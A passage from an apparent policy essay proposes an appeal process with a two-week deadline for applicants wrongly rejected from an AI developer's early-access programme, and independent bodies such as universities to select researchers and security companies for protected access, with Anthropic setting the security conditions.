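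An appeal process would help honest applicants whom a developer has wrongly rejected. At present they can only reapply to the same company. In an appeal, someone else would review the case and give a reason for the decision. The review would need a deadline of perhaps two weeks, because an applicant who wins after three months may have missed most of the head start from early access.

Independent selection would deal best with the conflict of interest. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers could let outside bodies, such as universities, choose which researchers get protection. A similar body could choose among security companies. Anthropic would set the security conditions and the number of places, and the body would decide who filled them. It would have to work quickly and have expert members who don't work for the applicants. It couldn't override a government, so if the US government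 objected to a European agency having the model, the agency would still have to wait.
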